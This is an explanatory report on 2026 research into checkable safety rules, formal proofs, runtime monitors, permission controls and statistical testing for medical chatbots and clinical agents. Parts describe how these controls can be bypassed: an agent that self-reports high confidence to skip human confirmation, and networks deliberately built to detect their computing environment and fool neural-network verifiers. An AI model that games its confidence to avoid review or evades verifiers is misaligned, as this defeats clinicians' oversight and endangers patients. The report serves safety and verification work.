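In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built a layer of this kind for mental-health chatbots. The team drafted four checks from published guidelines, and two of its members, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, corrected and finalised them. The two trainees also independently marked which checks each of 94 patient messages made relevant. In the table, kappa measures their agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the US, 988 reaches the suicide and crisis line and 911 reaches the emergency services.

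| Check | Rule | Messages on which the clinicians agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911 | 80 of 94 | 0.59 |
| Referral | If severity is moderate or higher, the reply must suggest a licensed professional | 76 of 94 | 0.50 |
| Medication boundary | The reply must not give a dose of a medicine it names, or instructions for taking it | 93 of 94 | 0.88 |
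| Non-reinforcement | In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numeric target | 85 of 94 | 0.72 |

The clinicians agreed almost completely about medicines but much less about crises and referrals. They chose the same severity level for only 59 of the 94 messages, though their ratings were within one level of each other for 89. For 52 messages, the team settled a disagreement by using the more experienced clinician's label, so the reference answers depend heavily on one person's judgement.

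Some disagreements came from gaps in the rules. For one message, the rules left unclear whether self-harm includes injuring oneself without wanting to die. One clinician decided in writing that it does, and that disordered eating does not count as self-harm. The team added this decision to the crisis check.

The checks depend on sixteen facts, seven about the message and nine about the reply. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, determines fifteen of them, and a text search determines whether the reply contains 988 or 911. Four of the message facts are crisis signals: an indication of planned harm, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, and a question about medication quantities. Any one of them sets the severity to "crisis". Otherwise, severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for difficulty in daily life.

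For the painkiller message, suppose that the chatbot's draft names the medicine, gives a dose and suggests seeing a doctor. If the extractor gets every fact right, the code proceeds like this:

```
Message:  question about medication quantities  = yes
          self-harm or disordered eating        = no
Reply:    988 or 911                            = no
          suggests a professional               = yes
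          names a medicine and gives a dose     = yes

Severity:             crisis
Crisis resources:     broken -> block and give crisis resources
Referral:             satisfied
Medication boundary:  broken -> block
Outcome:              block and give crisis resources
                      (the crisis check has priority)
```

The layer fails closed, meaning it treats an undetermined crisis signal as present, unknown distress as high, and an unclear conversation as one about self-harm. Lyu and colleagues used an SMT solver, which searches for combinations of values that satisfy given conditions, to confirm that the four checks have seven intended properties.

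### Fixed rules compared with a language-model judge

Lyu and colleagues compared this layer with a language-model judge on 294 conversations, each with one message and one reply. The judge, also Llama-3.3-70B, received the full text of the rules and decided in one step whether the reply broke them. It reached the same outcome as the layer in only 104 conversations, or 35.4 percent. The two agreed 95.2 percent of the time on the medication boundary but only 48.6 percent on crisis resources. The judge gave identical verdicts on three runs, so chance variation does not explain the disagreement.

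The largest group of disagreements came from replies that already gave a crisis number. Of the 65 replies containing 988 or 911, the judge marked 55 as lacking a required crisis resource. Used as a fact extractor, the same model found the resource in 54 of those 55, so it could find the number but did not apply the rule correctly. Even when the judge wrote out its reasons, it made the error on 54 replies.

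The layer cannot make this mistake because it decides by text search. The judge did not receive the search result, so the difference between them reflects the design of the two systems as well as the judge's reasoning.

The judge raised fewer false alarms than the layer. Of the 81 conversations that clinicians labeled as not breaking the crisis-resources rule, the layer wrongly flagged 39 (48.1 percent) and the judge 23 (28.4 percent). In a separate group of 50 messages chosen as harmless, the layer blocked 22 replies and the judge 4. Each missed 2 of the 13 real breaches, but 13 breaches are too few to compare their sensitivity. A clinic that used the layer instead of the judge would therefore interrupt many more ordinary conversations, with no evidence so far that it would catch more crises. However, its staff could trace every false alarm to a particular fact.

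### Why a revision increased blocking

After the clinicians answered the open questions about the rules, the team revised the layer. They added self-injury as a trigger for crisis resources, defined an acute spike in distress more narrowly, and reworded the questions for the fact extractor. They then measured the effect on 500 new prompts from a benchmark of borderline health questions designed to detect chatbots that refuse too much. The layer blocked 30 replies (6.0 percent) before the revision and 80 (16.0 percent) after it.

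Under the narrower definition of distress, the extractor stopped returning "no" for 56 prompts and left undetermined whether there was an acute crisis. The code's fail-closed policy was to assume a crisis in such cases, so it blocked all 56 replies, even though the narrower definition should have reduced the number of blocks.

Because the layer stores its facts, the researchers could separate the effects of the new rules and the new facts. When they applied the new rules to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed. When they applied the old rules to the new facts, the layer blocked 74 replies. The new facts therefore account for 44 of the 50 additional blocks, and the rule changes account for a net 6.

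Unknown facts also explain nearly all of the 364 replies to which the layer added a line recommending professional help. In 359 of them, the layer added the line because the extractor had not graded distress or difficulty in daily life. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, and the paper concludes that the layer is not ready for use with patients.

If the code had treated unknown facts as harmless, it would have blocked 24 replies, but it would have offered no protection in a real crisis that the extractor could not classify. If it had sent every conversation with an unknown fact to a person, staff would have had to review 431 of the 500. After seeing these figures, the clinicians chose to keep the fail-closed policy.

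The revision helped on the 94 messages the clinicians had labelled. Going by the paper's percentages, unneeded crisis signals fell from 55 to 30 of the 76 messages that didn't need one, while missed signals rose from 1 to 3 of the 18 that did. A change that looks like an improvement on familiar messages can still greatly increase blocking on others, so developers need to repeat the whole test after rewording even one question.

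### Why correct rules cannot repair wrong facts

Let m be a conversation, e(m) the list of facts the extractor produces from it, and R the rules. The layer's decision is R(e(m)). A proof about R covers every possible list of facts, but it does not establish that the list accurately describes the conversation. If the extractor produces the same list for a suicidal patient and for one with a sore back, R makes the same decision for both.

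If the extractor misses the question about quantities in the painkiller message and grades the patient's distress as mild, the layer sets the severity to mild and no longer requires a crisis number. Failing closed does not help, because the extractor has given a definite wrong answer. The same can happen when the warning signs are spread over several messages, since this layer reads one message at a time. In one tested conversation, the extractor reported no numeric target in a reply that contained one, so the reply passed the non-reinforcement check, but the judge caught the breach.

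Correctly extracted facts do not guarantee a safe reply either. The medication boundary applies only if the reply names a medicine, so "You can take two more of them tonight" passes the check because it gives a dose without a name. This fault is in the specification rather than the extractor, and the clinicians could fix it by changing the rule.

### Checking treatment recommendations

*CORE-Acu* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules to a language model that recommends acupuncture points. More than 1,200 prohibitions from classical texts and modern guidelines are stored in a graph. One forbids needling LI4, a point on the hand, during pregnancy. Software extracts the patient's conditions from the request and the proposed points from the answer, then looks for forbidden combinations. If it finds one, it sends the broken rule to the model and prompts a revision. After five failed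 attempts, the software withholds the answer and requests human confirmation.

The team tested three versions on 1,000 cases kept out of training. The original 8-billion-parameter model broke a rule in 30.0 percent of cases. Training on acupuncture cases reduced this to 4.0 percent, and adding the check reduced it to zero. The check found 40 violations in the trained model's first answers, and the model corrected all of them within the permitted attempts.

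The count of zero violations is largely due to using the same graph to block violations and to count them. If the software missed a pregnancy mentioned in the request, the check would allow LI4 and the score would record no violation. The researchers also made sure that the graph covered all the conditions and points in the test cases. The more informative result is that the system never had to withhold an answer, so enforcing the rules left no test case without a recommendation. The experiment did not test whether following the rules protects patients.

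The violation rates of 4.0 percent, 9.2 percent (from physiological training) and 2.8 percent (from CareGuardAI) come from different rules, models and questions, so each is meaningful only against its own baseline. In all three cases, instructions or training removed most of the baseline violations, but not all. The only system to reach zero withheld answers that failed its check, and that zero covers only the violations the check could detect.

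### Rules that select guidance but do not check the answer

Formal rules can also guide an answer before the model writes it. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called VerClin that takes this approach. VerClin converts each guideline into conditions that call for it and exclusions that rule it out, then compares them with the facts of the case. The facts can support a condition, contradict it, do both or leave it unknown. Specialist language-model agents review the guidelines that match. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then receives the accepted ones, with high-risk guidance near the top, and writes the reply.

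VerClin's matching strictly enforces an exclusion when the facts support it, but it fails open when the facts are missing, meaning that the match still stands. If a guideline recommended a drug except in pregnancy and the patient had not said whether she was pregnant, the recommendation could still go forward.

The paper states explicitly that no program checks the final reply. GPT-5.2 could recommend a treatment from its general knowledge even if VerClin had correctly excluded it. In the painkiller example, the reply might omit the crisis number even if the prompt contained the right guidance on overdose risk.

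VerClin's reported results measure answer quality and do not include a violation rate. On the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional, drawn from clinicians' conversations with chatbots, VerClin scored 74.4. GPT-5.2 scored 41.2 with its default settings and 69.9 with the five most relevant guidelines added to its prompt. On the 1,000 cases of HealthBench Hard, VerClin scored 50.4 and GPT-5.2 with five guidelines scored 45.7. The two tied on 211 cases from a third benchmark. Fan and colleagues built the guideline catalogues from benchmark material and corrected the system using its failures on the same benchmarks, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar questions.

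### Permission checks for agents

The patient also asked for more painkillers. An agent can act on such a request only through tools, which are functions that other software runs for it, such as reading a record or placing an order. Each call to a tool contains definite values, like a drug code, a quantity and a patient number, so the software can check the call before running it without having to interpret a paragraph.

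With a fixed tool list, the agent can use only the functions developers have approved. If no function on the list can order a controlled drug, the agent cannot order one, whatever the patient writes or the model generates. This is a stronger guarantee than any check on language can give, but it depends on how narrow the functions are. An agent that can send free text to a pharmacy could request the drug in a message. One that logs in with a doctor's account may have all that doctor's permissions.

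Developers can require a clinician's signature for actions that the agent may prepare but not complete. The software saves the agent's order as a draft, and only a licensed clinician's account can release it. The agent must not have access to that account. The signature guarantees that a clinician approved the order, but a busy clinician may approve an incorrect order without reading it closely.

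*An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) proposes both kinds of control for heart and lung surgery. In its design, six agents share a list of ten functions, and each agent has limits on what it may do. A human must always confirm changes to a surgical plan, decisions to discharge a patient and recommendations about anaesthesia. The system also checks proposed actions against a list of drug contraindications and sends any conflict to a person.

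Other actions that affect care, such as assigning a bed, need human confirmation only if the agent rates its own confidence below 0.75. If the rating is missing, the software sensibly fails closed, treating it as zero and calling a person. But an agent that is wrong can still proceed if it reports 0.9. So unlike the mandatory confirmations, which are hard constraints, the confidence threshold is only as reliable as the model's assessment of its own work. The results listed in the paper's abstract are design specifications, not measurements of how often the agents kept to their limits.

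Other projects have used similar controls. A permission check between GlucOS and its insulin pump covers a very short list of actions. Doctors in Utah's renewal pilot had to approve the first prescriptions.

In 2025, Google researchers tested a form of clinician approval for conversations. Their guardrailed version of AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, was instructed to interview patients without giving them individual medical advice, and a second language-model agent checked its replies for such advice. The system then drafted a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient, which a primary care physician reviewed and could edit. The researchers compared the system with clinicians working under the same restriction in 60 simulated consultations. The ban on advice during the interview depended on language models and could fail like any learned filter, but the drafts could not reach the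 patient until a physician released them.

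## Can it be proved that a rule will never be broken?

Developers can prove that a set of explicit rules never permits a forbidden action, whatever facts are entered. Nobody can yet prove the same about everything a chatbot might write, and no proof can establish that the facts in a patient's record are true.

The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of values satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To prove a safety rule, a developer uses the solver to search for a patient for whom the rule would be broken. If the solver shows that no such patient can exist, the rule holds for everyone the conditions describe.

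### Searching for a patient who breaks the rule

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) applies this method to thrombolysis for stroke. The study encoded the 2019 update of the American stroke guideline, not the 2026 edition. Its encoding forbids the clot-dissolving drug alteplase if the patient has bleeding in the skull, a systolic blood pressure (when the heart contracts) of 185 or higher, or a diastolic pressure (between beats) of 110 or higher.

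The researchers also wrote a faulty version that left out the diastolic limit, a slip that a programmer could easily make. With s for systolic pressure and d for diastolic, the solver's task looks like this:

```
Faulty rule:     give alteplase if s < 185 and there is no bleeding
Unsafe patient:  s ≥ 185, or d ≥ 110, or there is bleeding
Question:        can one patient satisfy both lines?
```

A systolic pressure cannot be both below 185 and at least 185, and bleeding cannot be both present and absent, so the only possible violation involves diastolic pressure, which the faulty rule doesn't check. The solver returns a counterexample, such as a patient with a pressure of 170/115 and no bleeding. The developer can run the rule on this patient and confirm that it recommends the drug.

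Adding "d < 110" to the rule closes the gap. Each of the three unsafe conditions now contradicts part of the rule, so the solver reports that no patient can satisfy both lines. The solver proves this for every possible pair of pressures by finding contradictions rather than testing each pair.

The proof depends on which values the developer declares possible. If the developer limited diastolic readings to between 40 and 109, the faulty rule would pass because the solver would never check 115. A simple precaution is to use the solver first to check that the declared values allow a patient whose readings are known to be dangerous.

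The study applied the same method to two more guidelines. Under American paediatric guidance, feverish babies aged 8 to 60 days who look well are admitted if they are 21 days or younger, and older ones are not sent home if any of five findings is abnormal. The 53 possible ages and five yes-or-no findings give 1,696 combinations, and the solver proved the faithful encoding safe for all of them. When the researchers left one blood count out of the encoding, the solver found that the rules would send home a 22-day-old whose count was abnormal.

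The third guideline calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy if sustained blood pressure reaches 160 systolic or 110 diastolic. Changing "or" to "and" would leave a patient with only one severe reading untreated. The researchers introduced all three errors, which were not in the published guidelines.

In the early 2000s, a European project called Protocure translated clinical guidelines for newborn jaundice and type 2 diabetes into Asbru, a language for describing treatment plans. Its researchers then proved properties of the plans with a theorem prover that a person had to guide. Much of the benefit came from the translation, which exposed ambiguous and incomplete passages before anyone attempted a proof. An SMT solver needs far less guidance, but someone still has to translate the guideline.

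### Missing data and repeat visits

Some safety rules compare two patients. For example, a triage system should never treat a patient as less urgent because a measurement is missing. This is a monotonicity property, meaning that a change in one direction (losing information) must never move the result in a particular direction (towards less urgency).

To check that a missing measurement never lowers a patient's urgency, the developer gives the solver two copies of the same patient, identical except that one lacks a measurement, and asks whether the incomplete copy can receive a lower urgency. Suppose the rules send anyone with an oxygen level below 90 percent to emergency care and everyone else to a routine appointment. If the software sends patients with an unknown level to a routine appointment, the solver returns a patient whose level is 85 percent in one copy and unknown in the other.

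The property is stricter than it looks, because a patient with a missing reading must be rated at least as urgent as the same patient with the worst possible reading. This amounts to failing closed. With these rules, everyone without an oxygen reading would go to emergency care.

Other rules cover a whole course of care. If a patient mentions at one visit that she cannot afford food, the clinic's software should keep that need on its task list until somebody deals with it. Suppose a clean-up rule closes any task that nobody has touched for four visits. Each visit looks fine by itself, but at the fifth the need disappears although nobody has dealt with it.

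Bounded model checking searches for any sequence, up to a set number of visits, in which a task closes without being resolved. The developer describes how the record can change from one visit to the next. The solver gets a copy of the record for each visit and uses that description to link each copy to the next. The clean-up rule passes with a limit of four visits, but with a limit of five the solver finds the counterexample.

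A result of no violations therefore covers only sequences up to the limit. K-induction can sometimes remove the limit. The solver proves that the first k visits contain no violation, and that k consecutive visits without a violation are never followed by a visit with one. Together, these proofs rule out a violation at any later visit. The second proof can fail even when the rule is never broken, or it can take too long. In either case, the result is "unknown".

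### CIV-Bench

The same study released CIV-Bench, a set of 832 small, synthetic rule sets, each paired with a safety property. The rules can violate the property in 612 of the sets but not in the other 220. The eight clinical areas include triage with missing data, drug contraindications, escalating cases of self-harm to clinicians, and keeping track of social needs across visits. Extra "stress" items either contain a single dangerous override among many irrelevant rules or require arithmetic over several measurements.

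The researchers determined the correct answers by trying every input or exploring every state a rule set could reach, without using a solver. They then compared four automated methods. The random tests used 1,000 inputs or event sequences per item. The language-model judges, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, read each rule set and property with neutral names substituted, so that no label revealed the answer.

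| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Wrong verdicts reported | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 17 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 43 | 0.004 seconds |

Qwen3-8B found all 528 violations in the clinical areas and made all 17 of its errors on the stress items. The figures for this model are not quite consistent, because it missed 10 violations and never abstained, yet the paper counts only 6 of its verdicts as wrongly declaring a rule set safe.

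Three physicians, from internal, emergency and hospital medicine, independently judged a readable subset of 30 items. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm on the other 10 items. The majority found every violation that needed up to three conditions to coincide, but only one of the four that needed six. The physicians often disagreed (kappa 0.22). On the same 30 items, the solver and the judge found all 20 violations, and random testing found 18.

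### Why random tests miss rare combinations

Suppose a rule set uses twelve yes-or-no facts and fails for only one combination of them. There are 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. If all are equally likely, each random test has a 4,095 in 4,096 chance of missing the failure, and the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is

```
(4095/4096)^1000 ≈ 0.78
```

Suppose a system's rules depend on 12 yes-or-no facts, which have 4,096 possible combinations, and only one combination breaks a rule. A developer who ran 1,000 random tests would see no failure about 78 percent of the time and conclude that the rules were safe. Even 12,000 tests would miss the failure about 5 percent of the time, because random draws repeat some combinations and skip others. Testing each combination once would be quicker than running 12,000 random tests and certain to find the failure, but this becomes impractical as the number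 of facts grows, because 40 yes-or-no facts have about a trillion combinations.

Random testing also tends to miss failures that depend on a sequence of visits, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with each visit. If any of five equally likely events can happen at each visit and the failure needs one exact sequence of six, a random sequence has a 1 in 15,625 chance of triggering it, and 1,000 random sequences miss it about 94 percent of the time. In 27 of the 43 CIV-Bench violations that random testing missed, the software dropped an obligation only after a particular series of visits.

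Random testing found every violation that involved up to four conditions or visits, but only 56.5 percent of those that involved six and 35.7 percent of those that involved twelve. The groups with the most conditions or visits are small, so their percentages are rough.

A combination that is rare among random inputs may be common on a ward. Old age, poor kidney function, a blood thinner and a long list of other medicines tend to occur in the same people.

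### How much the benchmark result is worth

The most obvious objection to the solver is that GPT-5.5 did just as well. The researchers predicted before the comparison that the solver would find more violations than the alternatives. They report that it found more than random testing did, but not more than the stronger judge.

When a judge classifies rules as unsafe and supplies a patient as a counterexample, a developer can run the rules on that patient to confirm the violation. All of GPT-5.5's counterexamples passed this check. When a judge classifies rules as safe, there is no patient to test. A judge that misses none of 612 violations could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.6 percent, and a new rule set may be harder than the ones tested. The solver's verdict of "safe", by contrast, follows from a search that covers every combination. For a hard constraint, this difference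 matters more than the detection rates. The paper also emphasizes that the judge is slower, but six seconds is short for a check that a hospital runs when it changes a rule.

The judges in CIV-Bench also had an unusually easy text to read, a short and complete list of rules. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of what clinical agents had done and showed 416 faulty records to six openly available models. Given only an agent's final answer, the judges could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56 percent of the correct records. They did considerably better with access to the clinical evidence. MedGemma, a medical model, was the only one of the six to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. These findings do not contradict the CIV-Bench result, because judging an agent's work on a patient record is a different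 task from judging a list of rules.

The solver's perfect score on CIV-Bench mainly confirms that the researchers translated the rules into the solver's language correctly. The benchmark contains only finite sets of decision rules, and a correctly built solver must reach the right answer for any such set. Real rule layers are larger and include doses, decimals and time intervals. The study did not test one from a working hospital system.

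*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its authors work for Waymark, which provides medical and social services to Medicaid patients. They directed a language model to write the verification code and a first draft of the text. They have released the code and benchmark, so others can repeat the measurement.

The most instructive problem was a bug in the verifier, which for a time reported that a rule held whenever the solver timed out on an item. The researchers noticed because the verdicts disagreed with answers they had worked out independently, and they changed the software to report "unknown". A hospital checking its own rules would usually have no independent answers to compare against. It could instead have a second solver repeat the check, and refuse to release any rule set without an explicit proof, so that a timeout also blocks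 the release.

### What a proof about rules leaves open

The solver can prove only one of the several conditions that must hold to protect a stroke patient from a forbidden dose of alteplase.

| Claim | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The encoded rules never permit alteplase at a diastolic pressure of 110 or more | A solver's proof |
| The hospital's software behaves like the encoding | Generating the software from the encoding, or comparing the two on many cases |
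| The learned model cannot place an order without passing the rules | Inspecting every route into the ordering system |
| The recorded pressure is the patient's pressure | Checking the cuff, the time of the reading and the data feed |
| 110 is the right limit | Clinical studies and review of the guideline |

The proof in the first row covers what the rules let through, not how good the learned model is. It would be just as valid if the model proposed alteplase for every patient at 170/115.

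The insulin system GlucOS illustrates the problem in the second row, because its developers had to translate the app's code by hand before they could prove anything about it. The mental-health checks by Lyu and colleagues illustrate the fourth, because the solver confirmed their logic but could not correct a fact that the extractor got wrong.

The last row covers more than the number. Under the stroke guideline, staff may lower a patient's blood pressure and then give alteplase. If the software uses the pressure on arrival, it would refuse the drug to a patient who arrived at 190/100 and is now at 170/95. The proof would still succeed, because it checks only that the rules never permit a forbidden treatment. Rules that never allowed alteplase would pass too. Developers should therefore also use the solver to find a patient who would receive the drug, and have a clinician judge whether the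 right patients can receive it.

People can make errors when they translate a rule into logic. "Every sign of self-harm must be followed by an alert" could mean an alert before the next reply, within ten minutes or at any later time. To catch such errors, two people can encode the rule separately and use a solver to search for a case where their versions disagree. If there is one, a clinician can say which version is right. This check won't catch an error if both people misread the rule in the same way.

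*SoK* (2026), a survey of 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking, warns that an unnoticed mistranslation makes a solver's certificate "confident nonsense". It also found no framework that combines guarantees about separate components into a guarantee about the whole pipeline. Clinical systems have the same problem. A proof about the rules, a measured error rate for the fact extractor and an audit of the ordering system are different kinds of evidence, and no accepted method combines them into a single guarantee for the patient.

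### Proofs about neural networks

It would be simpler to prove that the learned model itself never makes a forbidden recommendation. Researchers can do this for some networks. They specify a range of inputs, such as every blood pressure above a limit, and try to show that the network's output stays within a safe range for all of them.

Exact verification is difficult because there can be too many cases to check. In a common type of network, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so a solver may have to consider two cases per unit. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

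Faster tools calculate upper and lower bounds on what each layer can output. If every final output within these bounds is safe, the property holds. If not, the tool can split the inputs into smaller regions and try again until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

Researchers compare neural-network verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verification as an open problem, despite progress. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. That scoring would suit clinical safety, where an inconclusive result is much better than a false assurance.

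Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a tiny margin, to allow for rounding, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Under the new rules, the organisers treat a rival's proof as wrong only if the counterexample is exact, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to a boundary can still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic.

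Verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, while hospitals would run one that rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how serious this difference can be. In the common 32-bit format, for instance, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs.

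The researchers built networks that detected such differences and changed their behaviour in a chosen computing environment. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. The attacks were deliberate, and ordinary rounding usually changes an output very little. But even a very small change can push an output over a dose limit if it is already close. A fixed check that compares the final dose with the limit avoids this problem because it examines the number the network produced on that computer.

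Such proofs are even harder for language models. A message is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only observe a model's answers may, in the worst case, have to try every possible message. Proof becomes practical only if a formal description can restrict the allowed messages, as a form with fixed choices does. The property itself is also hard to state, since "never encourages self-harm" has no exact mathematical form.

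### Monitoring rules over whole conversations

Even when nobody can prove in advance that a chatbot will follow a rule, software can check each conversation as it happens. Several systems from 2026 do this for rules about the order of events, such as "After a sign of self-harm, give no dose until a human joins."

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A language model labels the events in each message, and a program called TRAC tracks what the rule still requires. The rule doesn't restrict doses until there is a sign of self-harm. If, in the eighth message, the patient mentions wanting to die, TRAC records that no dose may follow until a human joins. If the chatbot gives a dose seven messages later, TRAC reports a violation and can identify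 both events. A filter that reads one message at a time could miss the connection.

TRAC can give three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or not yet decided. It can report a violation of a rule that a human must "eventually" join only if the rule has a deadline, and the same is true of any obligation.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect, so any wrong verdict must come from a labelling error. In tests on simulated deliveries, cooking and science tasks, small labelling models combined with TRAC found violations more reliably than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help, which suggests they had trouble following the order of events. On artificial logs with a simple rule, the smaller models began to lose accuracy when the two relevant events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models stayed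 accurate on simple rules across as many as 1,000 steps but also became less accurate on complex ones. None of the tests involved patients or clinical conversations.

GPT-5.5 got its perfect score on CIV-Bench by reading compact rules and looking for a possible failure. These judges had to follow events through a long log, which may explain why their results differ.

A monitor can have bugs, like the timeout error in the CIV-Bench verifier. *LEANGUARD* (2026) addresses this by proving its monitor correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The central theorem is that, for every rule in the monitor's language and every history of events, the monitor returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the rule's formal meaning. The language can express time windows, such as "within the last ten minutes", as well as "at some earlier point". The theorem does not show that the recorded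 events match what happened.

Some monitors also act before a breach. An extended version of TRAC samples ways a task might continue over the next three steps. If a violation looks likely, it reminds the model of the rule, chooses a different output or switches to a more cautious model. This lowered violation rates, but a sample of possible futures can miss the one that occurs. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gives a firmer guarantee by running an SMT solver while the agent generates an action. If the action would break a rule, the system backs up and generates another. Its developers tested it on retail customer service and airline bookings, where the software's own database holds most of the relevant facts. In a clinic, many of the relevant facts would first have to come from what a patient says.

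## How much can testing show about a rule that must never be broken?

Testing can reach parts of a clinical system that no proof covers, such as what a chatbot writes to a frightened patient. But however many tests a system passes, they show only that its violation rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. That limit depends on the number of tests, how similar they were, and whether anyone would have noticed a violation.

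### The limit after zero violations

Suppose a system breaks a rule in a share p of cases. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left is the solution of

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
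```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean independent tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Violations that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

CORE-Acu's check found no violations in 1,000 acupuncture cases. Even if the check could recognise every violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, its developers would need about 300,000 tests without a violation. For 99 percent confidence, they would need about 50 percent more tests.

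A single violation in 1,000 tests raises the upper confidence limit on the violation rate to about 0.47 percent. If the developers then fix the fault, the 999 passes apply only to the old version, and the new one needs its own tests.

Only tests in which the rule applies should count towards n. If only 50 of 1,000 test messages show a risk of suicide, the limit for a rule about crisis numbers is 5.8 percent.

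Even a small failure rate matters when a system has many users. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, within weeks of its release. If one in 1,000 of them (an invented figure) had an emergency each day, a tool that missed 0.3 percent of those emergencies would fail 120 people a day.

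### Tests that resemble one another

Testers often write a few dozen templates and vary the patient's age, sex or wording. If 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, and the system treats all 20 versions of each template alike, the testers have only 50 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.30 to 5.8 percent.

Usually the versions are similar without being interchangeable. Statisticians describe the similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the versions behave independently and 1 if they always give the same result. With m versions of each template, the effective number of tests is

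```
n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)
```

For 1,000 prompts in groups of 20, a ρ of 0.2 gives about 208 effective tests and a limit of 1.4 percent. Testers can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, so they have to use a value from an earlier test or assume the worst case.

Similarity weakens only the clean results. One confirmed violation still disproves "never", even if the other 999 prompts were nearly identical to it.

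### When the judge makes mistakes

If a language-model judge catches 85 percent of violations, it flags them at a rate of 0.85p, where p is the true violation rate. The upper limit on p after 1,000 tests with no flagged violations therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.35 percent.

That is a small correction, but the 85 percent is an estimate. In the mental-health study by Lyu and colleagues, for example, the judge caught 11 of 13 real breaches. With so few breaches, the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 59 percent, which would put the limit near 0.5 percent.

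The correction also assumes that the judge misses violations at random. If it misses every dose in replies that don't name the drug, running more tests won't reveal the problem.

False alarms inflate the measured violation rate. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable replies will report about ten violations in 1,000 clean conversations. Testers can try to subtract the false alarms, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. Suppose the judge flags 1.2 percent of replies and catches 85 percent of real violations. If its false-alarm rate is exactly 1 percent, the true violation rate is about 0.24 percent, but if its false-alarm rate is 1.2 percent, the true violation rate is zero. When violations are rare, it is safer to have people read every flagged reply and a random sample of the replies that passed.

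### Different prompts, runs and versions

The limit applies only to the kind of conversation the testers sampled. Real patients leave out symptoms, misspell drug names and repeat what a relative told them. *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating several phrasings of the same question to see whether rewording alone leads to an unsafe answer.

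A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently each time. If it breaks a rule in one run out of 20 on a particular prompt, testers who run that prompt three times will miss the failure about 86 percent of the time. They would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With a fixed number of tests, they learn more about the overall failure rate by trying many different prompts than by repeating a few, but they can find out whether a pass was luck only by repeating the prompt.

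Updates make testing harder because evidence about last month's model applies to this month's only if the relevant behaviour has stayed the same, which is what testers need to find out. A company that updates its chatbot monthly and wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 each time needs 300,000 new tests a month. Reusing old prompts takes less work and will catch faults that return, but a model trained on those prompts may pass them without becoming any safer on others.

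### What medical benchmarks measure

Most published scores for medical chatbots, such as OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, measure the average quality of their answers. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations started by clinicians. Physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each task, and *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the resulting score runs from 0 to 100 and is adjusted for length.

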